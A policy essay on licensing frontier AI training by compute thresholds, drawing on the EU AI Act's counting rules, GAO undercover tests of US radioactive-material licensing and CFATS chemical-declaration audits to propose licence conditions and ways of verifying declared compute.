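Erben and colleagues work through the case of Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made more helpful by collecting answers from several models, having another model grade them, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. Under the two tests, the answers and grades don't count, because another developer could use them. The training counts, and so does calculating how likely the model was to give each answer before this training, because the results are of no use for any other model. The counted steps took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the compute used for the whole model. Erben and colleagues cite a rise from 58.2 to 61.2 in average test scores from this sort of training, so even an accurate count of compute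 can be a poor measure of how much a step achieved.

Partly because many steps are so small, they would let developers leave operations out of the detailed accounts if these add up to less than 20% of the total, though the authority could still ask for them. They chose 20% because it is slightly more than the measurement error left after averaging the two methods of estimation. This saves paperwork, but a developer that left out nearly 20% could have used almost 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP while declaring less than 10^26. The exemption could also cover a whole phase of reinforcement learning. For a licence, letting developers estimate the small items roughly would be safer than letting them leave the items out.

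### When the counting rule decides

Suppose a law requires a licence at 10^26 FLOP. A developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice questions, which it keeps private. Failed runs take a further 2 × 10^25.

| What the law counts | Total (FLOP) | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
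| Erben and colleagues' two tests | 9.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The Commission's rule | 1.07 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Everything, including failed runs | 1.27 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row. If the Commission's rule counted only the practice questions the developer kept, and that was a tenth of them, the total would be about 9.35 × 10^25 and the developer wouldn't need a licence.

The two middle rows differ by about 16%, well within the 30% error that the Commission allows. A legislature that cared about this difference would need a smaller margin of error as well as a clear definition. It could also make the definition matter less by requiring developers to apply from about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, as suggested earlier, since this developer would then have to apply under all four rules.

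A licensing law would also have to deal with plans that change. A developer might honestly expect to stop at 9 × 10^25, then find that more reinforcement learning works unusually well. It could carry on training under the AI Act once it had notified the European Commission, but a licensing law would make it stop until it had permission, so it would have good reason to apply early.

### When a second company modifies the model

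Many companies adapt models that someone else trained. The AI Act places the duties on the model's "provider", roughly the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

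For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $9 million to $18 million at the prices used earlier. For a small model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third is 10^23 FLOP, or $70,000 to $140,000. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

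An earlier draft was much stricter on small companies. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it would have set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for most general-purpose models, an amount of computing that costs only $2,000 to $4,000.

Anyone who modifies a model enough to cross the final threshold usually has to document only their own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, including notification, because the Commission thinks the original developer can't foresee the effects of such a large change.

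If a modifier can't estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk. This is lower than a third of the true figure for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the original developer's secrecy makes the rule stricter for the modifier, who can't do anything about it. A licensing law could avoid this by requiring developers to state the total training compute whenever they release weights.

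The one-third rule works better in the AI Act, where it decides who writes the documentation, than it would for licensing. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company later adds 2.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company would need a licence under the one-third test, because the first never reached 10^26 and the second added only 31% of the original amount. The Commission calls its test "indicative" and could depart from it in a particular case, but a developer must have a firmer rule to know whether it needs permission to train.

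### Narrowing the gap without catching everyone

Developers can reach a dangerous level of capability without any single large declared run. Counting rules can narrow that gap, but each imposes a burden, which is often heavier for smaller developers relative to their size.

The most useful rule is probably that anyone who trains an existing model further starts from its previous total rather than from zero, and needs a licence if the new total is over the threshold. On its own, this rule would be far too harsh. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is already over a threshold of 10^25, so a small company would need a licence to spend a few hundred dollars training the model to answer questions about plumbing.

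One remedy, modelled on Seveso's 2% rule, could be to require a licence only from someone who adds more than 2% of the threshold, while still counting smaller additions toward the model's total. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the exemption would cover anyone who added up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million. That would exempt nearly all small companies, but the second company in the example above would need a licence. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the exemption would end at $140,000 to $280,000, still far above the price of ordinary fine-tuning. The 2% figure comes from chemical regulation and has no special meaning for AI, so a legislature might reasonably choose another figure, such as 5%.

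Another rule would treat all work towards one model as a single project, whoever does it. The Commission has proposed a similar approach for a different part of the AI Act. Under its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk uses, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system that a company has split into parts is assessed as a whole, to prevent circumvention. Small developers working alone would lose nothing under such a rule, but it would be harder to apply to open collaborations, where volunteers or universities pool their computers, because someone would have to be responsible for all of them. Under the guidelines on general-purpose models, that is usually the coordinator.

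Counting private synthetic data also narrows the gap, but it may be the hardest rule for small developers to follow. A large company can keep logs of its own chips, but a small one that pays to use another company's model usually can't find out how many parameters the model has, so it can't calculate how many operations its requests took. The authority could publish standard figures for operations per million tokens for the main commercial models, or let small developers leave this item out unless they were already close to the threshold.

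## Examining applicants and writing the conditions

When an applicant's total amount exceeds the threshold, an official must decide whether to grant the licence and what conditions to write into it. The American system for radioactive material is a useful case because government investigators have tested it undercover three times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares the work with 40 states that issue their own licences. The NRC (2026) counts about 2,700 licences of its own and 20,000 licence holders in those states.

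### From application to renewal

The examiner starts with the applicant's identity. NRC guidance from 2006 suggested 12 checks, such as searching for the company online and asking the state whether it was registered, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them.

The applicant must also name a trained radiation safety officer and show that its staff are fit to handle the material. A company with at least a Category 2 quantity must investigate every employee who can reach the material unescorted. These checks matter because an employee may steal the material. In 2019 a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, planned to release the material at a mall.

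The applicant next states where it will store the material and makes promises about handling it. For example, a company with portable gauges promises to bring them back to its office before taking them to another building site.

NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) describes the current security rules, which depend on the category. Companies with Category 1 or 2 quantities must go over the site's layout and the planned response with the local police every year, and those with Category 2 material must check every week that it is still there. The NRC reviews an applicant's security measures before licensing Category 1 or 2 quantities, but not before licensing Category 3.

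A careful authority visits the premises before granting a licence. The licence states the maximum quantity of each isotope that the holder may have at one time. Most licences expire, and renewal gives the authority another chance to examine the holder. Between renewals, an American holder must apply for an amendment when certain details change.

### Three undercover tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first tested this process in 2007. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO investigators had registered two companies that existed only on paper. One applied to the NRC and the other to a state that issued its own licences. PBS (2007) identified the states involved as West Virginia and Maryland.

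Nine days after the investigators mailed the first application, an NRC examiner phoned to explain what was missing, including the promise to bring gauges back to the office. The investigators faxed the promise, although the company had no office. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied, and nobody from the NRC had visited.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*, the licence allowed five portable gauges, which builders use to measure moisture and density. It was printed on ordinary paper with little protection against forgery. The investigators altered it to remove the limit and faxed copies to two suppliers, who together would have sold them 45 gauges. One offered a volume discount. A supplier said it checked each order against the limit on the faxed licence but did not ask the NRC whether the licence was genuine.

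The americium in the 45 gauges would have been enough for Category 3. Category 2 takes ten times as much americium, which could require up to 450 gauges. The NRC (2007) replied that a bomb made from the gauges would give people about as much radiation as a CT scan. That may be true, but Kutz and colleagues worried mainly about panic and the cost of cleanup.

The Maryland examiner said she would inspect the office and storage before granting a licence, so the investigators withdrew their application. The NRC suspended its own licensing until it could decide what to change, then announced that it would visit or interview new applicants. An independent panel later found that the NRC's published guidance had shown the investigators every check the agency would make, as reported in Government Executive's *Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (2008).

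The second test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), was harder to pass because officials now visited the sites. The investigators leased empty premises for three fake companies and did not try to make them look like working businesses. Each company applied for a single Category 3 source just below the Category 2 threshold. Two applications failed because of what officials saw on their visits. In one of these cases, according to GAO's report as quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, officials wanted a much more developed site first. In the third case, the official accepted the company's assurances, and the company got the licence.

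The investigators showed the real licence to one seller and an altered copy to another, and both agreed to sell. If each source had been at 90% of the Category 2 threshold, together they would have reached 180%. White (2016), a physicist at the NRC, acknowledged that GAO could have received double the authorised quantity.

In the third test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one and used it to buy Category 3 material from two sellers, who took payment and shipped it. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the material stayed under the control of the shippers and sellers. They didn't try to buy Category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers must verify the buyer's licence for those.

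A third seller, based abroad, contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state told the FBI, which contacted GAO. No American rule required that seller to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

### What would have stopped the investigators

A sceptical visitor can stop a fake company from getting a licence, but to catch a forged or altered licence, the seller has to check it with the issuer.

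Confirming a licence with its issuer would not stop someone from using it twice. Suppose the investigators in 2016 had sent the unaltered licence to both sellers. Each order would have been within the limit, and the issuer could have truthfully confirmed the licence to both. The authority would have needed a running total of purchases to notice that the two orders together exceeded the limit.

The United States has most of this in place for Categories 1 and 2. Companies must report each sale to a national tracking system by the end of the next business day, and sellers can check a licence in a separate verification system that draws on the tracking data. But NRC officials told GAO that a fully automatic check was impractical because the licences are so complex. The software would have to work out how much more each holder could buy.

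For Category 3 sources, the NRC has adopted only in-person visits. Since 2019 its guidance has required officials to visit every unknown applicant. In 2009 its staff proposed tracking Category 3 sources, but the commissioners split two to two. In 2021 the commissioners again decided against tracking, and NRC documents show that they also rejected new security rules to stop people from combining Category 3 sources into a Category 2 quantity.

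The commissioners did ask for a rule on checking licences. The staff's draft would have required sellers of Category 3 quantities to check licences through the verification system or by contacting the issuer. The commissioners split two to two again in March 2024, and NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) announced the end of the project a few weeks later.

In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Wright (2024), a commissioner who voted against the rule, thought that it would burden thousands of licence holders without any safety benefit, and saw no evidence of a threat that would justify it. GAO's main counterexample is a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, which involved less than a Category 3 quantity of caesium-137 and cost $156 million, including clean-up. The NRC counts only deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, whereas GAO also counts evacuations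 and economic damage. If economic damage counts at all, requiring sellers to make a phone call seems reasonable.

By March 2026 the NRC had taken no further action on seller checks, according to GAO. It had also postponed work on QR codes and other security features for licences, and expected to finish that work in early 2027.

The NRC's newer proposals would mostly loosen the rules. One would let companies use portable gauges, the type of device in the 2007 test, after registering, paying a fee and certifying that they understood the requirements. The NRC argues that most gauge licences are nearly identical, so examining each application separately wastes effort. Inspections would continue, and a general cap would keep each company below a Category 2 quantity. That cap alone would not have stopped the 2007 purchase, since 45 gauges reached only Category 3. The other proposal would end the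 weekly checks of Category 2 material and require meetings with the police only every three years. In September 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 31 March 2027 as the date for both final rules.

An authority that licenses frontier training should worry more about a real developer, or a front company, that rents chips from several cloud providers than about a fake AI company with an empty office, which it would probably notice. Suppose a developer has a licence for 3 × 10^26 FLOP and buys 2 × 10^26 from each of two providers. Each order is within the limit, but the total exceeds it by a third. Providers could prevent this by checking the licence with the authority before each large order and reporting the operations they supply. The running total should be easier to automate than the NRC's, because a compute licence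 needs only one limit rather than one for each isotope. A developer with its own chips has no seller to check its licence, so the authority would need other evidence.

### Who would decide on compute

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences, which a national regulator would issue:

- A training licence would cover models above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how it would shut down a system that became too dangerous.
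- A compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s. They would have to track their hardware and verify who their customers were.
- An application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if they didn't make the model significantly more capable.

The threshold for the compute licence is very low, at the peak speed of roughly 100 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The low threshold would make it harder to split a run among small providers, but many data centres that couldn't train a frontier model alone would also need licences.

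A board would set the thresholds with scientific advice and could order a model's shutdown. ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities in models of any size. One rule is that AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. Read literally, this could forbid using one model to grade another's answers for training, as the Allen Institute did for Tülu 405B.

An earlier proposal required even more permits. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, described in its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary by the blogger thezvi, a new federal agency would have issued separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. It would have scored each application on factors such as the developer's security,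 compute budget and ability to predict the model's capabilities. Developers of low-risk tools, such as those for weather forecasting, could have used a form of less than two pages.

The scores would also have depended partly on the applicant's reputation and resources. The blogger thezvi objected that a company could spend heavily on preparing a run without knowing what score it needed, and that officials could favour insiders, but also thought that developers could find ways around purely technical rules. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 version, *Model Legislation*, bases permits on independent private audits, which would leave less of the examination to officials.

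The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is weaker than it first appears. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data, weights or other information on request. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

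But the department would only send the developer a report on the risks, and the bill would not let it forbid release because of a bad result. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model internally. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless describes the bill as regulation in practice, because the duty to provide information comes with a penalty. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licences. The bill will lapse with the current Congress unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

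The three designs also differ in what happens if the authority does not answer:

| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence | Stage | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | National AI regulator | Risk plans and shutdown procedures | Before training and before some later modifications | No deadline, so the developer presumably waits |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | New federal agency | Scored application | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | The developer presumably waits |
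| Risk Evaluation Act | Nobody approves the model; the Department of Energy tests it | Test results and materials the department requests | Before release | A developer that has cooperated can probably release |

A licensing law should set a deadline for decisions. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed authority will license runs that nobody has examined. If it counts as refusal, the authority can block a run without giving reasons. A fairer rule might require the developer to wait but let it ask a court to order a decision.

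The US government's recent practice shows the problem with leaving the standard unclear. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, said in August that the government was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. In August the government reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers but did not publish it.

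A developer can't prepare evidence for a standard it hasn't seen, but GAO's investigators got their first licence partly because the NRC had published its whole procedure. An authority can avoid both problems by publishing what an applicant must prove and keeping some of its checking methods secret.

### Conditions for a model that doesn't exist yet

Because nobody can test a model before it is trained, a training licence has to include conditions that apply as the model's abilities appear.

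Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A licence could require tests on certain checkpoints and set the results that would stop the run. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, applicants would have had to explain how they expected capabilities to develop and how they would respond to surprises, including by stopping the run. For models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP that didn't yet need a permit, developers would have had to test every month and stop training if the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks.

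Monthly tests are too infrequent for the largest clusters. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so the run would finish before the first monthly test. Scheduling the tests by compute would be better, for instance at 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

Testing also takes time. If those 100,000 chips stood idle during three days of tests, the delay would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, about a tenth of the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. If they kept training instead, they would add about 10^25 FLOP before the results arrived. Letting the run continue is reasonable at early checkpoints, where a surprise is less likely to be dangerous, but a pause may be worth the money at later ones.

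A partly trained model may also seem less capable than it will be after post-training, so the licence should require the developer to give the saved copy a short round of post-training before testing it. Even then the tests could miss an ability, so the score that stops the run should be well below a dangerous level.

Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will score 30% on a test of practical virology, and a checkpoint scores 55%. The developer would have to stop training, tell the authority and wait for written permission to continue. If the score was close to the forecast, training could continue without waiting for the authority to reply. A slow authority would then delay only the runs whose scores were far from the forecast.

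A developer could avoid most stops by forecasting very high scores, so the licence also needs some fixed limits, and a high forecast should mean stricter security from the start. That would give developers a reason to forecast honestly, but it wouldn't prevent them from training a model to do badly on the tests.

Deciding whether to release a model requires a different standard. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress) defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that test, an official would need to know how likely a catastrophe was, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. Specific limits on what a model may help people do would be easier to apply.

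Tests before release can't find everything. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, argues that governments also need reports of harmful incidents so they can learn as the technology changes. A licence should therefore require its holder to keep reporting such incidents after the training run ends.

### A specimen licence

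Here is what a licence might contain for a run of up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same 100,000 chips about 87 days. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Condition | What the licence would require |
|---|---|
| Start | The licence takes effect after an inspector has visited the data centres and confirmed the security measures |
| Compute ceiling | 3 × 10^26 FLOP for one named model, including reinforcement learning and any later training |
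| Checkpoints | Tests at 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at the end of training, and before the developer uses the model internally or releases it |
| Security | Agreed protection for the weights, and background checks on everyone who can copy them |
| Reporting | A weekly count of operations, with security incidents and results above the forecast reported within 24 hours |
| Changes | Written approval before the developer raises the ceiling, adds a data centre or changes the training method substantially |
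| Expiry | Training must end within 12 months of the grant, but the duties to protect the weights and report incidents continue |

A breach of any condition would be a ground for suspension.

The ceiling should be slightly above the developer's forecast, so that a small change of plan doesn't stop the run. But a ceiling of ten times the forecast would make the examination meaningless, because the authority would be permitting a much larger run than the one it examined. The checkpoints fall after about 9, 29 and 58 days, so the authority would have three chances to stop the run before it finished.

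A rule requiring approval for changes has to exempt routine ones. Developers adjust training runs constantly, and an authority that had to approve every adjustment would soon be approving them without reading them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have required a new training permit to add features that weren't in the original permit, and thezvi complained that it was unclear what counted as a feature. The NRC's proposal for gauges would let companies make certain changes by notifying the agency instead of seeking approval, and a compute licence could treat smaller changes the same way.

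The licence needs a much shorter term than the ten years India allows. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a developer that waited two years to use its licence could train a model that would have taken 6 to 9 times as much compute when the authority granted the licence. With a 12-month limit, the multiple would be at most about 3.

A run that took longer than its licensed 12 months would need a renewal. As in India, a holder that applied on time could continue until it received a refusal. This would be fairly safe for training runs because the ceiling and the remaining checkpoints would still apply, so a slow decision would give the developer more time but would not let it use more FLOP.

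## Checking that the declared quantity is true

The specimen licence would require a weekly count of operations, but the developer would do the counting. Hazardous-materials regimes have the same weakness. An authority that oversees thousands of sites can visit only some of them, and it learns most of what it knows from forms that the owners fill in. How much this matters depends on how often the forms are wrong and how often the errors change a decision. American auditors estimated both rates for one large programme.

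### A random sample of declarations

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began to enforce in 2007, aimed to protect chemical sites from terrorists. Any site that held at least a threshold quantity of one of 322 chemicals had to fill in an online survey. The threshold was 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) for butane, which is flammable, but only 15 pounds (7 kg) for oxygen difluoride, which a terrorist could steal and use as a weapon. DHS used the answers to pick out the high-risk sites and sort them into four tiers. Those sites needed an approved security plan, while the other 80% or so had no further duties.

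A site with a toxic chemical also had to report its "distance of concern", which is how far away a cloud of escaping gas could kill or seriously injure people. The owner calculated this by entering the chemical, the amount and the type of terrain into an online tool from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DHS then used the distance to estimate how many people an attack would kill.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) tested these distances. The auditors drew a simple random sample of 475 sites from the 36,811 that had filed by January 2015, and found 91 that reported toxic chemicals above the threshold. For each, they entered the site's own figures into the EPA tool and compared the result with the distance the owner had reported.

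From this they estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites, or 44%, had misreported the distance. These figures are deliberately cautious, taken from the low ends of GAO's 95% confidence intervals (ranges that allow for chance in the sampling). The central estimates were 4,173 of 7,749 sites, or 54%.

On the central estimates, 2,384 sites reported too short a distance. These were 57% of the sites that got it wrong, and the rest presumably reported too long a distance. One site with more than 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes) of ammonia reported 0.9 miles, when the correct distance was at least 2.4 miles. Area grows with the square of distance, so DHS would have counted the people in only about a seventh of the area at risk.

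Errors in both directions suggest confusion more than cheating, since an owner who wanted to avoid regulation had no reason to overstate the distance. Conflicting government instructions may have caused some of the confusion. The EPA let owners take into account walls and drains that would contain a spill, but DHS told owners to ignore them because it was worried about sabotage. Anyone who copied the EPA figure onto the DHS form could have understated the distance by mistake.

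The audit measured only mistakes in the calculation. GAO took the declared amounts of each chemical as given, so a site that had lied about how much ammonia it held but calculated correctly would have passed.

Few of the errors seem to have changed a decision. DHS put corrected distances for the sampled sites into its sorting tool and found one site that might be in the wrong category. GAO had no access to the tool, so it couldn't check this result, but it scaled it up to an estimate of 85 sites nationally, with a range from 2 to 543. About half of the toxic sites had wrong distances, but if 85 is right, only about 1% of all toxic sites were in the wrong category as a result. One case in a sample is weak evidence for any figure.

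The more serious flaw was that DHS verified distances only for sites it had already classed as high-risk. If an error had kept a site out of that group, nobody would have looked at it again. A compute authority that audited only its licence holders would make the same mistake, because it would never examine a developer that declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was 10^26. Auditing some of the declarations just below the threshold would help, and would cost little because there would be few of them.

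Owners were not much more reliable at meeting their security commitments than at reporting distances. Of the 69 high-risk sites with finished inspection reports by February 2015, 34 had missed at least one deadline in their own security plans. DHS gave them more time and penalised none of them.

### Better checks, then no programme

DHS then fixed much of this, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). From October 2016, DHS calculated the distance itself, using facts that owners entered about the chemical and how they stored it. Officials also began to review nearly every form by hand. By February 2018 they had rejected 1,956 forms from 1,799 sites, mostly for routine errors such as a wrong flammability rating. Officials also rechecked the 158 sites that could do the most harm. DHS had carried out 83 inspections by April 2015 and 3,553 by May 2018, in which inspectors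 compared the form with what they found on the site.

A compute authority could easily copy the central calculation. It would ask for the raw figures on the hardware and the model, then make its own estimate of the FLOP by both of the usual methods. This would remove most honest mistakes and stop developers from choosing whichever method gave the lower figure.

But a desk review can't catch a false figure that is plausible. Of the 29,195 sites that DHS had assessed with its new method, about 25,700 were not high-risk and so fell outside the inspection cycle. Sites registering for the first time that listed no chemicals of interest skipped even the desk review.

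The programme then ended for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend its legal authority for two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the bill then stalled in the Senate and the authority expired on 28 July. Senator Rand Paul alone had blocked it. Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced* reported his objections that the rules favoured big companies that could afford compliance officers and duplicated other agencies' work.

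Four months later, Murray (2023), the official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency no longer had an accurate national picture of where the dangerous chemicals were, and estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired some. Inspectors had been making 160 visits a month, and more than a third of these had found security gaps. At that rate, they would have found more than 210 gaps in the four months. Both estimates assume that the earlier trends continued, and Murray was arguing for renewal.

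Three years after the lapse, Congress had not restored the programme. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that the agency could not collect the information it needed to identify high-risk sites. When GAO asked for the data from before 2023, the agency no longer had it in a readily accessible form. The agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The agency had not assessed how the lapse had affected security. Many sites must still report their stocks to state and local officials under a different law.

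A register of AI chips would probably go out of date even faster than one of chemical tanks, because developers buy new chips so quickly. A legislature that wants an expiry date on its licensing rules could still make the reporting duty permanent, so that a later government wouldn't have to start again from nothing.

### West, Tianjin and Beirut

In April 2013, ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, blew up at a depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people and destroying or badly damaging 193 homes. The company had told the state health department that it kept up to 270 tons. But it had never filed a CFATS survey, although the threshold for this fertiliser was one ton, so DHS did not know the site existed. Filing might not have prevented the explosion, since the DHS rules dealt with theft and attack rather than fire.

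DHS compared its list with the EPA's in 2013 and wrote to about 3,300 sites that seemed not to have filed. According to GAO, 1,571 of them had already filed, but DHS had missed this because the two databases matched poorly. Another 1,056 did have to file, and DHS classed only 24 of those as high-risk, though for a hazard like this, finding 24 may well justify the effort. DHS also asked all 50 states for their lists, but only 14 responded.

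The authorities knew about the dangerous goods warehouse that exploded at the Chinese port of Tianjin in August 2015, killing 165 people and leaving eight missing. The official investigation found that it held 680.5 tonnes of sodium cyanide, a poison. This was about 42.5 times the most it was designed to store, which implies a limit of 16 tonnes. (Press reports often said 70 times, which would imply about 10.) The company also had 1,342.8 tonnes of potassium nitrate, or 53.7 times the design maximum. An inspector would hardly have needed to weigh the stock to detect such a large excess. Someone only had to compare the stock with the limit and act on the result. Excess stock was also an issue at the fireworks factory in Harda, India, that exploded in 2024.

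A ship brought 2,754 tonnes of ammonium nitrate to the port of Beirut in 2013, and that figure was probably right when someone wrote it down. The ammonium nitrate had been in a warehouse there for almost six years when some of it exploded in August 2020, killing more than 200 people. The FBI estimated that only 552 tonnes exploded, about 20% of the shipment. Thieves may have taken some of the other 2,200 tonnes, or it may have burned or scattered without exploding. Nobody had kept a reliable running record of the stock, so we can't tell from the two figures what happened to the rest.

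A compute licence also needs a running record. A total that was correct when pre-training ended may be far too low after a year of reinforcement learning, so the authority needs updates for as long as the developer keeps training the model.

### What a routine check is worth

Checks cost money, and regulators sometimes decide they aren't worth the expense, as the NRC did in April 2026 when it proposed ending the weekly checks of Category 2 sources.

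If each check takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, weekly checks would cost each holder $780 a year, or $780,000 for 1,000 holders. The accident at the University of Washington, which involved a smaller source, cost $156 million. On these assumed figures, the checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one accident of that cost every 200 years.

With weekly checks, the holder notices a loss within seven days, which gives the police a better chance of finding the material before it harms anyone, though the checks don't stop the theft itself. Under the existing rules, using the source counts as a check, so the extra work falls mostly on holders whose sources sit idle, and theft of those sources could also go unnoticed for longest. The case for keeping the checks therefore looks fairly good if economic damage counts, and weaker on the NRC's narrower measure of harm.

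### Checking a declared training run

Existing laws on AI rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements, and finds that none had an independent technical way to check that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had reported every relevant run. The review leaves out the American state laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and fine a developer that supplies false ones, which gives developers a reason to be honest but doesn't measure how much compute they used.

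An authority could use six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who must be trusted | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | What the developer believes or claims it used | The developer | Yes |
| Cloud provider's records | How many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long | The provider | Providers keep the records for billing, but not as a check on declared FLOP |
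| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Chip makers, sellers and owners | No, but it needs no new science |
| Power use | Roughly how much hardware was running | Whoever runs the meter | Meters exist, but can't identify AI training by themselves |
| Inspection | Which chips are on the site that day | The inspectors | The methods exist, but no regime uses them to check compute |
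| Rerunning part of the run | That the declared training really produced the declared result | Whoever runs the test computers | No, it needs more research |

The cheapest way to check a developer's declaration is to compare it with the cloud provider's records. Providers already record chip-hours, chip types, network connections and power draw for billing. These records are fairly credible because the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer will dispute any hour it didn't use. That safeguard disappears if one company owns both the chips and the model, as some of the largest developers do. And if a developer splits a run across several providers, each provider has records of only its own share.

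Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example took about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 35 million.

Providers could also use software that recognises AI training from patterns in power and network use. In one set of tests, such software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. Even at that accuracy, many flags would be wrong if training runs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would correctly flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. A flag would therefore justify questioning the customer but not suspending a licence. The tests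 also used cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works on customers who try to disguise their training runs.

A chip registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such chips, so a registry could start with a short list of sources. It would show how much computing an owner could do, but not what the owner did with it. Owners could also move chips without updating the registry. To detect this, a computer could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a correct answer within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 km of that computer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such computers would cost less than $1 million over several years, which is very little compared with the price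 of the chips.

Power use gives a rough ceiling on the amount of computing. The cluster of 100,000 chips that reaches 10^26 FLOP in 29 days would draw about 100 megawatts and use roughly 70,000 megawatt-hours over the run. If its owner declared only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that would imply the chips had averaged 12% of their peak speed, well below the usual 20% to 60%. The authority would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been doing. There might be an innocent explanation, since a cluster that also serves chatbot users or runs a climate model uses just as much electricity. No published study gives the rate of false alarms from detecting AI training by its power use, so a meter reading shouldn't be the only evidence for a penalty.

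An inspector can count the chips and compare them with the registry, the bills and the meter. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of work and shows only what was there on the day. Nvidia's H100 chips contain counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure against tampering by the owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work started now, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034.

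### Rerunning a sample

None of these methods shows what the chips computed. An authority could find out by repeating a small part of the training and checking whether it gets the same result.

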